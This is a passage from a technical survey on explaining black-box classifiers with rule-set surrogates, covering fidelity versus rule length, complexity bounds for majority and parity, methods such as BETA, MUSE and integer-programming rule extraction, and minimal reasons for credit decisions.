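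These sizes are numbers of clauses and don't include how many conditions each clause has. CFIRE's second step favours large sets of features, so its clauses can be long, and 14 clauses over HELOC's 23 features may take a long time to read. The rules also depend on the local explainer. On the wine data, the average F1 score was 0.66 with KernelSHAP and 0.40 with Integrated Gradients.

Müller and colleagues don't compare CFIRE with a rule set fitted directly to the black box's answers, so their results don't show whether computing local explanations first is worthwhile. MAGIX, which uses LIME to select the conditions for its rules, offers some evidence. When Verma and Gupta replaced LIME with a simple search for frequent conditions, fidelity with 20 rules fell from 90% to at most 57% on the abalone data but rose from 72% to 81% on the forest data.

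MAGIX is also used commercially in a marketing platform that chooses content for website visitors. At one financial company, it produces a daily report of nearly 300 rules with an average fidelity of 71%. Marketing staff scan the rules for patterns that contradict expert knowledge or the law, and switch the model off if they find one. This is a sensible use of a surrogate, but a report without such patterns is weak evidence that the model is acceptable, since the rules fail to predict 29% of its answers.

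### Finding readable features

People choose the features used in the clauses, and these need not be the black box's inputs. McCarthy and colleagues replaced pixels with the contents of six squares because a clause about pixels would mean nothing to a reader. This translation is easy for a small grid but much harder for photographs, texts or records of online behaviour.

In a dataset of Facebook "likes" studied by Ramon and colleagues, users had liked an average of 170 out of 55,814 pages, so a condition about a single page applies to hardly anyone. The researchers automatically grouped related pages or words into "metafeatures". Their explanations use the share of a person's likes that falls into each group, while the black box still uses the individual pages. They fitted decision trees with at most five levels to the answers of logistic regression models on nine datasets. Average fidelity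 was 6 percentage points higher with metafeatures than with the original features. Fidelity rose from 75.1% to 81.7% on the Facebook data and from 63.2% to 83.7% on the Flickr data.

Someone still has to work out what each group means, usually by looking at its most typical members. Ramon and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the groups make sense to people. Categories designed by experts avoid this problem, but their fidelity was lower on both datasets that had them. On one set of film ratings, fidelity was 71.5% with expert categories, 75.5% with individual films and 78.9% with automatic groups.

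For images, the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which replaces the last layer of an image classifier with a layer of yes/no concepts and learns rules from them. It names each concept after the objects in the image regions that activate it. One rule classifies an image as a bathroom if the model detects no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. Read alone, this rule would also apply to a beach, so it makes sense only given the types of image in the data and the rule's place in a fixed order. Since NeSyViT changes the network, its rules describe the modified classifier rather than the original.

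Gao and colleagues look for readable features inside language models. Their method, J-Miner, translates a model's internal activations into words from its vocabulary, and each variable records whether a certain word turns up in the translation. It then fits a Boolean formula with at most five conditions to the model's answers. The table compares its fidelity with that of a constant answer and of a weighted sum of up to 16 variables for words that actually appear in the text:

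| Task | Constant answer | Words in the text | Boolean formula on internal variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% |
| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% |

The internal variables do far better than words on most tasks, but they are easy to misread. In one example, the variable "amazing" was active for a text that complained about a film and did not contain the word. Across the six tasks, the text contained the variable's word in only about 10% of activations. "NOT bad" in a formula therefore means only that the method did not detect the variable "bad". The text may still contain the word or express disapproval. J-Miner also needs access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders often lack.

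A language model can also supply the features used in the rules. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026), the features are plain-language statements, and a language model judges whether each one is true of a text. Any error in these judgments becomes an error in the classifier's training data. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) has language models write the rules themselves, and mentions auditing other language models as a possible use. Both methods build new classifiers instead of surrogates, but the same features could describe a black box.

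*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's concepts to build surrogates for two black boxes, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, which are themselves language models that decide whether a prompt is harmful. For each decision, a separate language model proposes concepts for and against it, such as "weapon making request" and "video game context". The method keeps only concepts that fit the words LIME finds influential, then merges similar ones into general rules. Fidelity ranged from 71% to 98% for Granite Guardian and from 57% to 97% for Llama Guard. The highest figures came from HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests, so a surrogate that always answers "harmful" would also do well there. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, fidelity was 74%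 for Granite Guardian and 60% for Llama Guard.

Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules help people predict the judge's decisions. They showed 18 colleagues either these rules or rules based on individual words, and asked them to predict the judge's decision on ten prompts from XSTest. The group shown these rules was right 60% of the time, and the other group 58%. The difference was not significant, and both groups did only slightly better than guessing.

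## How much agreement a longer rule set buys

A rule set with enough clauses can match any black box that works on binary features. But people can only read a short one, so it matters how much agreement each extra condition adds. A handful of conditions gives most of the possible agreement for some black boxes, while thousands of clauses still leave many disagreements for others.

### At least three of five

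Suppose a black box uses five binary features, A to E, and answers "yes" when at least three of them hold. All 32 possible inputs are equally likely, and 16 of them get a "yes". Here are some rule sets that describe it:

| Rule set | Complexity | Inputs on which it agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clauses | 0 | 16 | 50% |
| A | 2 | 22 | 69% |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | 6 | 26 | 81% |
| (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C) OR (D AND E) | 12 | 28 | 88% |
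| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) OR four clauses of three conditions | 22 | 30 | 94% |
| All ten combinations of three features | 40 | 32 | 100% |

The first two units of complexity increase agreement by six inputs, while the last 18 increase it by only two. The rule set (A AND B) OR (C AND D) wrongly accepts two inputs, the one with only A and B and the one with only C and D. It also misses four inputs, each with E, one of A and B, and one of C and D. Each missed input can be fixed by adding a clause of three conditions, which adds 4 units of complexity.

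In column generation, λ, the dual variable for the length limit, estimates how much agreement another unit of length would add. If λ is 0.5 in a run on 1,000 cases, another unit would lower the relaxed loss by about half a case, or 0.05% of the data, which hardly justifies a longer rule set.

The gain from extra length also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose the five features usually go together, so that 80% of real cases have all of them or none, and the other 20% are spread evenly over the remaining 30 inputs. The single condition A agrees with the black box on 20 of those 30, so its fidelity is 80% + 20% × 20/30, or 93%. For the same black box, a rule set of complexity 2 now does almost as well as one of complexity 22 did on evenly spread inputs.

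### Parity

A parity function outputs "yes" when an odd number of features hold. Changing any single feature changes the output, so a clause that leaves out a feature covers as many "no" inputs as "yes" inputs. An exact rule set therefore needs a separate clause for every "yes" input. With n features, that is 2^(n−1) clauses of n conditions each. With five features, the complexity is 96, compared with 40 for "at least three of five". No Boolean function needs more clauses than parity, a result that Blais and Tan (*Approximating Boolean functions with depth-2 circuits*, 2013) credit to Lupanov.

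Blais and Tan show that much shorter rule sets can agree with parity on most inputs. Their construction divides the features into blocks. With four features and two blocks, it gives

(A AND B) OR (NOT A AND NOT B) OR (C AND D) OR (NOT C AND NOT D).

This rule set outputs "yes" if at least one of the two pairs contains an even number of features that hold. If the total number of features that hold is odd, one pair has an odd count and the other an even count, so "yes" is correct. If the total is even, the counts are either both odd, and the rule set correctly outputs "no", or both even, and it wrongly outputs "yes". It agrees with parity on 12 of the 16 inputs at a complexity of 12, while an exact rule set has a complexity of 40.

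In general, the construction disagrees with parity on a share ε of the inputs and uses 2^((1−2ε)n) clauses of (1−2ε)n conditions each. This is what it gives for 20 features:

| Fidelity | Clauses | Conditions per clause |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1,024 | 10 |
| 87.5% | 32,768 | 15 |
| 100% (exact rule set) | 524,288 | 20 |

The reduction is very large, but nobody could read any of these rule sets. Blais and Tan also prove that every rule set with this fidelity has a clause with at least (1−2ε)n conditions, so a better algorithm could not avoid long clauses.

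Under the Hamming loss used in the integer program of Dash and colleagues, even the small rule set for four features would be no better than the empty rule set. The small rule set wrongly accepts four inputs, each of which satisfies two clauses, so its loss is 8. The empty rule set also has a loss of 8, although it makes twice as many errors.

### Results for larger functions

"At least 51 of 100 features" is a majority function, like "at least three of five", and an exact rule set for it needs about 10^29 clauses. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007), in *Approximation by DNF*, proved that far fewer are enough for any fixed fidelity below 100%. For n features, the number of clauses needed is 2 to the power of a constant times √n, and they showed that only the constant could be improved. Quadrupling the number of features therefore doubles the exponent, whereas it roughly quadruples the exponent for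 an exact rule set.

A rough calculation shows why approximation helps so much here. Suppose each clause requires 20 features drawn at random from the 100, with repeats allowed. An input with 55 features satisfies such a clause with probability 0.55^20, about 55 times the probability for an input with 45. Half a million random clauses would accept about 96% of inputs with 55 features and 6% of those with 45. Most of the errors would fall on inputs close to the threshold.

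A different form of rule can be much shorter. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (2009) shows that with one more layer of ANDs and ORs, the exponent in the rule's size grows only with the fourth root of n. An "at least k of" operator, like the one in BoolXAI, expresses the function exactly in one line.

Most functions are far harder to approximate than majority or parity. Blais and Tan prove that for almost every function of n features, the number of clauses must grow at least in proportion to 2^n/n, even if the rule set may disagree with the function on a fixed share of inputs. This is because there are too few short rule sets to approximate all the functions. With 20 features there are 3^20 possible clauses, since a clause can require a feature, require its absence or ignore it. There are therefore at most 2^538,900 rule sets of 17,000 clauses. Each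 approximates at most 2^491,800 functions with a fidelity of 90% or more, so together they approximate at most 2^1,030,700. But there are 2^1,048,576 functions of 20 features, so nearly all of them need more than 17,000 clauses for a fidelity of 90%.

### Which black boxes are cheap to summarise

Many trained classifiers are much easier to describe than random functions. The easiest are those that nearly always give the same answer. The essay *Approximate Complexity Theory* gives the example of an AND of many features, where always answering "no" agrees with the function on every input but one. Black boxes that depend mostly on a few features are also easy to describe, and their summaries are more useful than a constant answer.

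Sensitivity to small changes gives a more general test. The total influence of a function is the average number of features whose value, if changed alone, would change the answer. It is about 1.9 for "at least three of five" and 5 for parity with five features. Blais and Tan use two facts about it:

- If no clause has more than w conditions, the rule set's total influence is at most w.
- If two functions of n features disagree on a share ε of inputs, their total influences differ by at most 2εn.

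Together these give a minimum length for the longest clause in a rule set that explains a given black box. Suppose a black box with 20 binary features has a total influence of 8. A rule set with 95% fidelity to it must have a total influence of at least 8 − 2 × 0.05 × 20 = 6, so at least one of its clauses has six or more conditions.

A user can estimate total influence by changing one feature at a time and running the black box again. But the theorem assumes that all inputs are equally likely, and real features are rarely independent. For example, anyone with a debt above $2,000 also has a debt above $1,000, so changing only one of these two features may produce an impossible case.

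A function with low total influence may still need a long rule set. O'Donnell and Wimmer constructed one whose total influence grows no faster than the logarithm of n, but which needs an almost exponential number of clauses for a fidelity of 99%. CNF rule sets do no better on it. The function is monotone, which means that adding a feature never turns a "yes" into a "no", and it is a counterexample to a conjecture of Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm. A user can therefore take high influence as a sign that short rules will fail, but otherwise has to fit rule sets of several lengths and measure their fidelity to find out.

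### Two-level decision sets

An early attempt to balance fidelity and length was BETA, which Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) describe in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*. It produces a two-level decision set, in which outer conditions define groups of cases and inner rules describe the black box's answers within each group. An invented example for credit might begin:

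- If the applicant rents: high risk if debt is above $1,000 and there are fewer than 5 accounts; not high risk if debt is at most $1,000.
- If the applicant owns a home: high risk if debt is above $20,000.

Joining an inner rule to its outer conditions with AND gives an ordinary rule, so the two-level form can't express anything that a set of ordinary rules can't. There is less to read, though, because a condition shared by several rules appears once at the top. BETA's count of conditions doesn't reflect this saving, since it counts an outer condition again for every inner rule.

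BETA mines candidate conditions and searches for a set of rules with a high weighted score. The score is higher when the rules agree with the black box, have few conditions, overlap little, cover more inputs, and use different features at the two levels. The user limits the number of rules, the number of groups, and the length of each part of a rule. The search guarantees about a fifth of the best possible score, but this guarantee is weak for the same reason as the one for Interpretable Decision Sets.

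Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues tested BETA on a five-layer neural network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy. BETA's rules matched the network's classifications in about 85% of cases using an average of ten conditions per rule, while the other rule learners needed at least 20 for the same agreement. BETA also reached about 85% agreement with five groups, whereas LIME needed about 20 local models.

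Ten conditions per rule is still a lot to read, and even five such rules would have a complexity of 55. The paper also doesn't report what share of people the network classified as healthy, so it is unclear how much better 85% is than always giving the same answer.

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) developed the method further under the name MUSE and applied it to bail decisions and high-school graduation as well as depression. A doctor who wants to know how a model's predictions differ for patients with different smoking and exercise habits can select those features, and MUSE then uses only them in the outer conditions. This restriction may lower the best achievable score and can't raise it, so the user may give up some fidelity or brevity to get an explanation that addresses the question.

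Two-level rule sets seem to work better on tabular data than on text. *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020) found that MUSE had higher fidelity than LIME on two tabular datasets but did poorly on text, where its conditions were based on which words were present.

### Rules taken from tree ensembles

When the black box is a random forest whose trees are available, a rule learner can take its candidate rules from those trees. According to Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, K trees of height h contain up to K × 2^h rules, one for each path to a leaf. A forest of 500 trees with two levels of tests therefore has up to 2,000 rules, from which the learner selects a few.

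Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, use integer programming to choose rules from a tree ensemble. Each training case must satisfy exactly one selected rule, as in a single decision tree. They limit the number of rules and prefer those that make few errors and share many conditions with the rest of the ensemble.

They compared this method with three others. For classification, they used 14 datasets and forests of 500 two-level trees, and allowed at most four rules. For regression, where the forest predicts a number, they used 22 datasets and three-level trees, and allowed 15 rules. The table gives averages on test data. "Disagreement" is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the rules and the forest, with the outcome scaled to have a variance of 1.

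| Method | Classification: rules | Classification: fidelity | Regression: rules | Regression: disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | 4.0 | 89.3% | 8.4 | 0.047 |
| RuleFit | 3.2 | 90.3% | 10.2 | 0.047 |
| SIRUS | 3.6 | 94.6% | 11.5 | 0.092 |
| Node Harvest | 2.5 | 82.1% | 8.0 | 0.065 |

The rule set reaches a fidelity near 90% with only four rules of at most two conditions each, a complexity of no more than 12. This result may not carry over to forests with deep trees, because no tree in these forests tests more than two conditions to make a prediction.

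The number of rules is a poor guide to fidelity when comparing methods. SIRUS kept the most rules in the regression test and had the largest disagreement, because it tends to choose rules with very few conditions. Its rules also contain an ELSE part, so each one is equivalent to two rules without one. The integer program counts errors against the true labels instead of the forest's predictions. Training it on those predictions, as in the usual surrogate procedure, might raise its fidelity without adding rules.

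Bonasera and Carrizosa agree that researchers should judge an explanation method at more than one point on the trade-off between fidelity and length. But their own comparison uses only one length limit for each task, so it can't show where extra rules stop helping. *Extracting Optimal Explanations for Ensemble Trees via Logical Reasoning* (2021) varied the number of rules selected and found that a relatively small selection came close to the fidelity of the full set.

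Some black boxes are harder to compress this way. In another experiment, Bonasera and Carrizosa applied the integer program to forests that classify time series, such as heartbeats or hand movements. The resulting rule sets averaged six rules and 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the forests. This 10-point gap means that average fidelity was at most 90%.

A user can instead ask for the shortest rule set that is good enough. *Forest-ORE* (Haddouchi and Berrado, 2024) does this for random forests. Its integer program favours few, short and reliable rules that together meet minimum levels of accuracy and coverage. By default, at most three rules can apply to any case. The user can lower the required accuracy slightly to see whether the rules become much simpler. To build a surrogate this way, one would set a minimum for fidelity instead of accuracy.

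### Fidelity first, brevity second

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) compares rule sets learned with and without pressure to be short. The black boxes are small neural networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, trained on three medical datasets. An evolutionary algorithm starts with 100 rule sets and changes and recombines them over 200 generations. In the first experiment, it selects only for agreement with the network's answers. In the second, it also selects for a small total number of conditions, and keeps rule sets that balance the two goals in different ways. Kodavanti and colleagues then take the most accurate rule set from each run.

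These are averages over ten runs in which the network was trained on the middle 80% of the data, which excludes extreme values. Accuracy is measured on test cases from the same range.

| Dataset | Conditions: fidelity only | Conditions: fidelity and brevity | Accuracy: fidelity only | Accuracy: fidelity and brevity | Accuracy: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 38.6 | 1.5 | 94.7% | 94.7% | 100.0% |
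| Heart disease | 132.4 | 7.0 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| Diabetes | 102.9 | 5.8 | 72.0% | 72.4% | 74.9% |

Selecting for brevity removed about 95% of the conditions and barely changed accuracy. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the long rule sets had fitted noise and outliers. An evolutionary search that doesn't select for brevity can also accumulate conditions that do nothing, so the length of those rule sets isn't good evidence of how many conditions the task requires.

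The algorithm trained the rules on the network's answers, but the accuracies in the table compare the rules with the true labels. We can work out the rules' fidelity to the network from these accuracies only for breast cancer, where the network was right on every test case and fidelity therefore equals accuracy. Fidelity was 94.7% with either 38.6 conditions or 1.5, so on this dataset adding conditions beyond the first one or two did not improve it. For heart disease, the accuracies of the network and the short rules are compatible with any fidelity from 78% to over 99%, and for diabetes with any from 47% to 97.5%.

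NeuroRule's conditions can also be harder to read than those of a plain rule set. A single condition may multiply a feature by a number, raise it to a power or compare it with another feature. Each rule has a weight, and the weights determine the answer when several rules apply. A default answer covers cases where none apply.

In a third experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues trained rules on random synthetic inputs, as someone without the original data would have to. Accuracy on real heart-disease cases fell from 90.0% to 83.5%. They attribute such losses to the rules copying the network's outputs in regions with little training data, where those outputs are unreliable.

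### What length does to readers

Shorter rules are worth some loss of fidelity only if they help people. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, readers did better with unordered rules than with a decision list, but the study compared two forms of model and doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The BETA paper includes a reader study with a similar limitation. Each of 33 participants saw one of three descriptions of the depression network and answered five questions, such as whether a woman aged 65 was certain to be classified as healthy.

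| Description | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| BETA | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| BETA, with outer conditions chosen to suit the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The last row comes from a separate group of 11 people. If the 33 participants were divided equally, each of the other groups gave 55 answers, so BETA's lead over Interpretable Decision Sets is about three answers. The differences in time are larger. But the descriptions differed in structure as well as length, and the questions tested whether people could follow the description, not predict the network.

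In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage and colleagues (2019) showed people decision sets and separately varied their size, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of repeated terms. Larger decision sets took longer to use, and new concepts slowed people down the most. Accuracy changed much less than speed, so people could generally still work out the answer if they took the time.

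Kodavanti and colleagues cite research by Lage's group to support counting conditions as a measure of readability. That count, like the complexity measure of Dash and colleagues, leaves out new concepts, which have the largest effect on how quickly people can use the rules. A clause that requires "high score on metafeature 12" has one condition, but a reader must first learn what the metafeature means. Replacing several familiar conditions with one new concept can therefore make a rule set shorter but slower to use.

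In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models* (2020), Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim collected about 3,000 judgments from online workers on how plausible they found different rules. The workers showed no strong preference for short rules, and in some domains they weakly preferred longer ones. One possible reason is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. Extra conditions may make a rule more convincing without making it agree more often with the black box, so asking readers which rule set they find most plausible is a poor way to decide how long it should be.

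## Using one clause to explain one decision

A person affected by a decision rarely needs to read the whole rule set. If the decision was "yes", one clause that the person satisfies is enough to explain it. A "no" is harder to explain, because the person failed every clause.

The rule set that won the 2018 FICO challenge is short enough to illustrate both. FICO, a credit-scoring company, gave contestants real credit data. To choose a winner, it considered how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who knew the field but did not see the model's prediction, and how long they took to go through. The winning rule set, which Lawless and colleagues print in full, predicts good repayment if an applicant satisfies either of these clauses:

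| Clause | Satisfactory accounts | Risk estimate | Revolving burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many accounts | at least 23 | at least 70 | at most 63 |
| Few accounts | at most 22 | at least 76 | at most 78 |

The risk estimate combines several risk markers into one score, and higher is better. The revolving burden is the applicant's revolving debt as a percentage of the credit limit.

Lawless and colleagues trained these rules on real outcomes, so a bank could use them to make its decisions.

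### Sufficient and minimal reasons

Marta has 25 satisfactory accounts, a risk estimate of 80 and a revolving burden of 40. She satisfies the many-accounts clause, so the rule set accepts her. These three facts are a sufficient reason, meaning they fix the output whatever the values of the other 20 features in FICO's data.

Marta's number of accounts doesn't matter either. With 22 accounts or fewer, she would satisfy the few-accounts clause instead, because her estimate is above 76 and her burden is below 78. Her estimate and burden alone guarantee a "yes". They form a minimal reason, which is a sufficient reason from which no fact can be dropped, because an estimate of 50 or a burden of 90 would lead to a refusal. If the bank quoted the many-accounts clause to Marta, it would be telling the truth, but she might conclude that she must keep at least 23 accounts open.

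The clause itself has no unnecessary condition. Someone with 20 accounts, an estimate of 72 and a burden of 40 fails only the condition on accounts and is not accepted. Marta would be accepted without meeting that condition because her estimate is well above the 70 that the clause requires. For an applicant with 25 accounts, an estimate of 72 and a burden of 40, all three facts would be necessary.

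Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel (2025) state in *Interpretable DNFs* that, for binary features, the facts in a satisfied clause are always sufficient, and some subset of them, possibly all, is a minimal reason. Many researchers call a minimal reason an "abductive explanation", and some use "sufficient reason" only for minimal reasons.

A program may miss the short reason if it doesn't encode how the binary features are related. Showing that Marta's accounts are irrelevant requires her estimate to be at least 70 and at least 76, and her burden to be at most 63 and at most 78. If the program treats these as unrelated features, the reason without the accounts has four conditions, one more than the clause. If it encodes that an estimate of at least 76 is also at least 70, and that a burden of at most 63 is also at most 78, two conditions are enough. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions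 in the presence of constraints* (2021) develops this idea and finds that such constraints lead to shorter explanations. It also shows that rules taken from a decision tree, though readable, may not be the shortest explanations.

### Explaining a refusal

Nils has 20 satisfactory accounts, an estimate of 72 and a burden of 50. He fails the many-accounts clause only because of his number of accounts, and the few-accounts clause only because of his estimate. An explanation of his refusal must include a failed condition from each clause, so it needs both facts. They are also sufficient, because with 20 accounts and an estimate of 72 he would be refused whatever his burden, so together they are a minimal reason.

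The same requirement follows from the CNF for "no", which De Morgan's laws give as

(accounts ≤ 22 OR estimate ≤ 69 OR burden ≥ 64) AND (accounts ≥ 23 OR estimate ≤ 75 OR burden ≥ 79).

Each bracket lists the ways to fail one clause. Picking one condition from each bracket gives nine combinations. One of them is impossible, because nobody has both at most 22 and at least 23 accounts. After removing conditions and combinations that add nothing, five patterns remain:

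| Reason for a refusal | Failed in the many-accounts clause | Failed in the few-accounts clause |
|---|---|---|
| estimate ≤ 69 | estimate | estimate |
| burden ≥ 79 | burden | burden |
| accounts ≤ 22 AND estimate ≤ 75 | accounts | estimate |
| accounts ≥ 23 AND burden ≥ 64 | burden | accounts |
| estimate ≤ 75 AND burden ≥ 64 | burden | estimate |

Nils may care less about the reason for his refusal than about what would reverse it. Raising his accounts to 23 or more would be enough, as would raising his estimate to 76 or more, but reducing his burden alone would not. The estimate is hard for him to act on, though, because it is a combined score and the rules don't show how to improve it.

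The reasons for a decision differ from the changes that would reverse it, as Olga's case shows. She has the same accounts and estimate as Nils but a burden of 70. Her refusal has two minimal reasons, accounts with estimate and estimate with burden. Raising her estimate to 76 would reverse the refusal. Raising her accounts to 23 would not, because her burden would then fail the many-accounts clause. Without a higher estimate, she would have to change both her accounts and her burden. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), which works through a decision with the same structure, calls the facts to change "necessary reasons" and notes that changing them may just produce the same decision for a different reason. If Olga's estimate fell to 68, for example, she would still be refused.

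Cooper and colleagues prove that if every decision has a short sufficient reason, every decision also has a short set of changes that reverses it. The proof takes a case with the opposite answer and copies the facts in its short reason. For example, Nils would be accepted if he had Marta's estimate and burden, because those two facts guarantee a "yes" for anyone. Some of the copied changes may be unnecessary, and here changing the estimate alone is enough. The converse fails for a parity function, where changing any one feature reverses the answer but a minimal reason must include every feature.

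The rules can also produce decisions that few lenders would defend. Pavel has 22 satisfactory accounts, an estimate of 80 and a burden of 70, so he satisfies the few-accounts clause. If he opened one more satisfactory account, the stricter limit on burden would apply, and the rule set would reject him.

An explanation for a "yes" need be no longer than one clause, but an explanation for a "no" can grow with the number of clauses. If ten clauses use different features, explaining any "no" takes ten facts. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a family of classifiers interpretable only if both answers always have short reasons. This holds when both "yes" and "no" can be written as rule sets with short clauses. Shallow decision trees meet this standard. So does "at least three of five features", although its exact rule set has ten clauses. Any three missing features explain a "no", because each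 clause requires at least one of them. A decision tree for the same function may have to test all five features.

Even short reasons can be numerous. Four clauses of four conditions each, all on different features, allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 minimal reasons for a "no". Cooper and colleagues show that if every decision has a reason with at most k facts, a rule set for either answer needs at most k^k clauses, so 256 is the limit for k = 4.

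### When more than one clause applies

No applicant can satisfy both clauses of the FICO rule set, because one requires at least 23 accounts and the other at most 22. In other rule sets, clauses can overlap. Suppose a rule set predicts high risk if an applicant either has fewer than 5 accounts, OR rents AND has a debt above $1,000. Rosa has 3 accounts, rents and owes $4,000, so she satisfies both clauses and has two minimal reasons for the prediction. If the bank mentions only the second clause, she may pay off her debt and still be classified as high risk. For an unwelcome "yes" like this one, the explanation should list every clause the person satisfies.

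Even a full list of satisfied clauses can omit a reason. Marta's minimal reason, an estimate of at least 76 with a burden of at most 63, is not a clause of the FICO rule set. Adding it as a third clause would change no predictions, so an algorithm designed to produce a short rule set need not include it. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that some methods for listing reasons miss ones like this because they generate only enough reasons to reproduce the classifier. This is a problem for anyone who needs all the reasons for a decision, for example to check it for bias. The number of reasons can grow exponentially, so the paper proposes computing one compact formula that represents them all.

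### How hard it is to find a minimal reason

One way to find a minimal reason is to start with the facts in a satisfied clause, or with all the facts about a refused applicant, and try dropping each in turn. A fact can be dropped if the remaining ones still guarantee the answer, but checking this is the hard part.

A "no" is easy to check as long as the features can vary independently. The facts guarantee a "no" if they make at least one condition fail in every clause, and a program can check the clauses one by one. For a "yes", different clauses may apply depending on the values of the missing features, as in Marta's case. With many features, a program may have to consider an enormous number of combinations. If a rule set accepts everyone, the minimal reason for any decision is empty, so a program that finds minimal reasons can also recognise such rule sets. *On the Complexity of Enumerating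 Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) uses this argument to explain why finding even one minimal reason is NP-hard in general.

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) compares types of classifiers by nine questions a user might ask. These include finding one minimal reason for a decision, listing the changes that would reverse it, and checking whether an increase in a feature can ever turn a "yes" into a "no", as an extra account does for Pavel. The paper proves that all nine can be answered efficiently for decision trees and that none can for DNF rule sets, unless P = NP. By this measure, rule sets are no better than random forests or neural networks. However, efficiency here is relative to the size of the model, and a decision tree may be much larger than a rule set that makes the same predictions.

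These results describe the worst case and matter little for a rule set that people can read. A rule set with a complexity of 30 has fewer than 30 conditions, which a SAT solver can check very quickly. The results matter more for long rule sets and for black boxes.

A minimal reason can be larger than the smallest one. Rosa's rent and debt are a minimal reason with two facts, but the fact that she has 3 accounts is enough by itself. Dropping facts one at a time can end at either reason, depending on the order. Finding the smallest reason is harder. *ExplAIner* (2026) builds on an earlier proof that finding a reason with at most k facts is NP-hard even for decision trees.

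### When the rule set stands for a black box

If the two FICO clauses came from a rule set fitted to the outputs of a bank's black box, Marta's estimate and burden would still guarantee a "yes" from the rule set, but not from the black box. How much to trust a clause would then depend on its precision, which was only 58% for one clause in the grid-world study by McCarthy and colleagues.

Explaining a refusal is even riskier, because the advice depends on what the black box would do if the applicant's data changed. According to the rule set, Nils would be accepted if he had three more satisfactory accounts. The only direct way to check this is to run the black box on an applicant like Nils with 23 accounts.

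Pedapati, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations*, carried out such tests systematically. For each case, a separate program looked for two contrast points by querying the black box:

- A "pertinent positive" keeps only a few of the case's departures from typical values but still gets the same answer. In their example, the black box refuses a loan to a 27-year-old with a salary of 50,000 and a debt of 30,000, and would still refuse it if the debt were 20,000.
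- A "pertinent negative" changes a few features and gets a different answer. In the example, the black box would approve the loan if the salary were 70,000.

A surrogate is consistent on a case if it matches the black box on that case, gives the same answer for the pertinent positive, and gives a different answer for the pertinent negative. Ordinary fidelity measures only the match on the original case.

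The black boxes were neural networks, and the surrogates were decision trees with at most five levels. Pedapati and colleagues compared trees fitted to the true labels, trees fitted to the black box's predictions, and trees built by their own method. The table gives the share of consistent cases for the four datasets on which the program could find both kinds of contrast point:

| Dataset | Fitted to true labels | Fitted to the black box's predictions | Own method |
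|---|---|---|---|
| Sky Survey (astronomy) | 31.1% | 33.6% | 48.8% |
| Credit card | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Waveform | 12.5% | 5.5% | 19.6% |
| Breast cancer | 18.8% | 22.5% | 50.1% |

The Sky Survey result is the most striking because the tree was consistent on only a third of cases, even though it closely matched the network's predictions. The network was right on 99.7% of test cases and the tree fitted to its predictions on 92.9%, so the two must have agreed on about 93%. The credit-card result is less informative because that tree was a poor surrogate. Its accuracy was 48.6% and the network's was 69.4%, so they can't have agreed on more than 79% of cases.

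The trees failed mainly on changes that reverse the black box's answer. Across the four datasets, the trees fitted to the black box's predictions gave the expected answer for 66% to 80% of pertinent positives but only 23% to 38% of pertinent negatives. An applicant like Nils, who wants to know what to change, would often get wrong advice from these trees. The score for pertinent negatives can even be too high, because with two classes, a tree that is wrong about the original case and gives the same answer for the contrast point passes the test by accident.

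The method of Pedapati and colleagues turns each pair of contrast points into a clause. If a salary of 50,000 leads to a refusal and 70,000 to an approval, the clause might require a salary below 70,000. The method rounds such limits to a fixed grid, adds bounds to keep the clause close to the original case, and uses the clauses as the features of a decision tree. This improved consistency on all four datasets, but the clauses are long. For the Sky Survey data, the most important clause places a lower and an upper limit on each of nine features. Adding the contrast points to the training data of an ordinary tree instead reduced consistency on that dataset to 3.9% of cases. Pedapati and colleagues warn that their trees are still proxies and may not reproduce the black box's reasoning.

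### Clauses made for one decision

One can look for a clause that explains a particular decision of the black box, rather than take one from a global rule set. The methods for doing this differ in where the clause has to hold.

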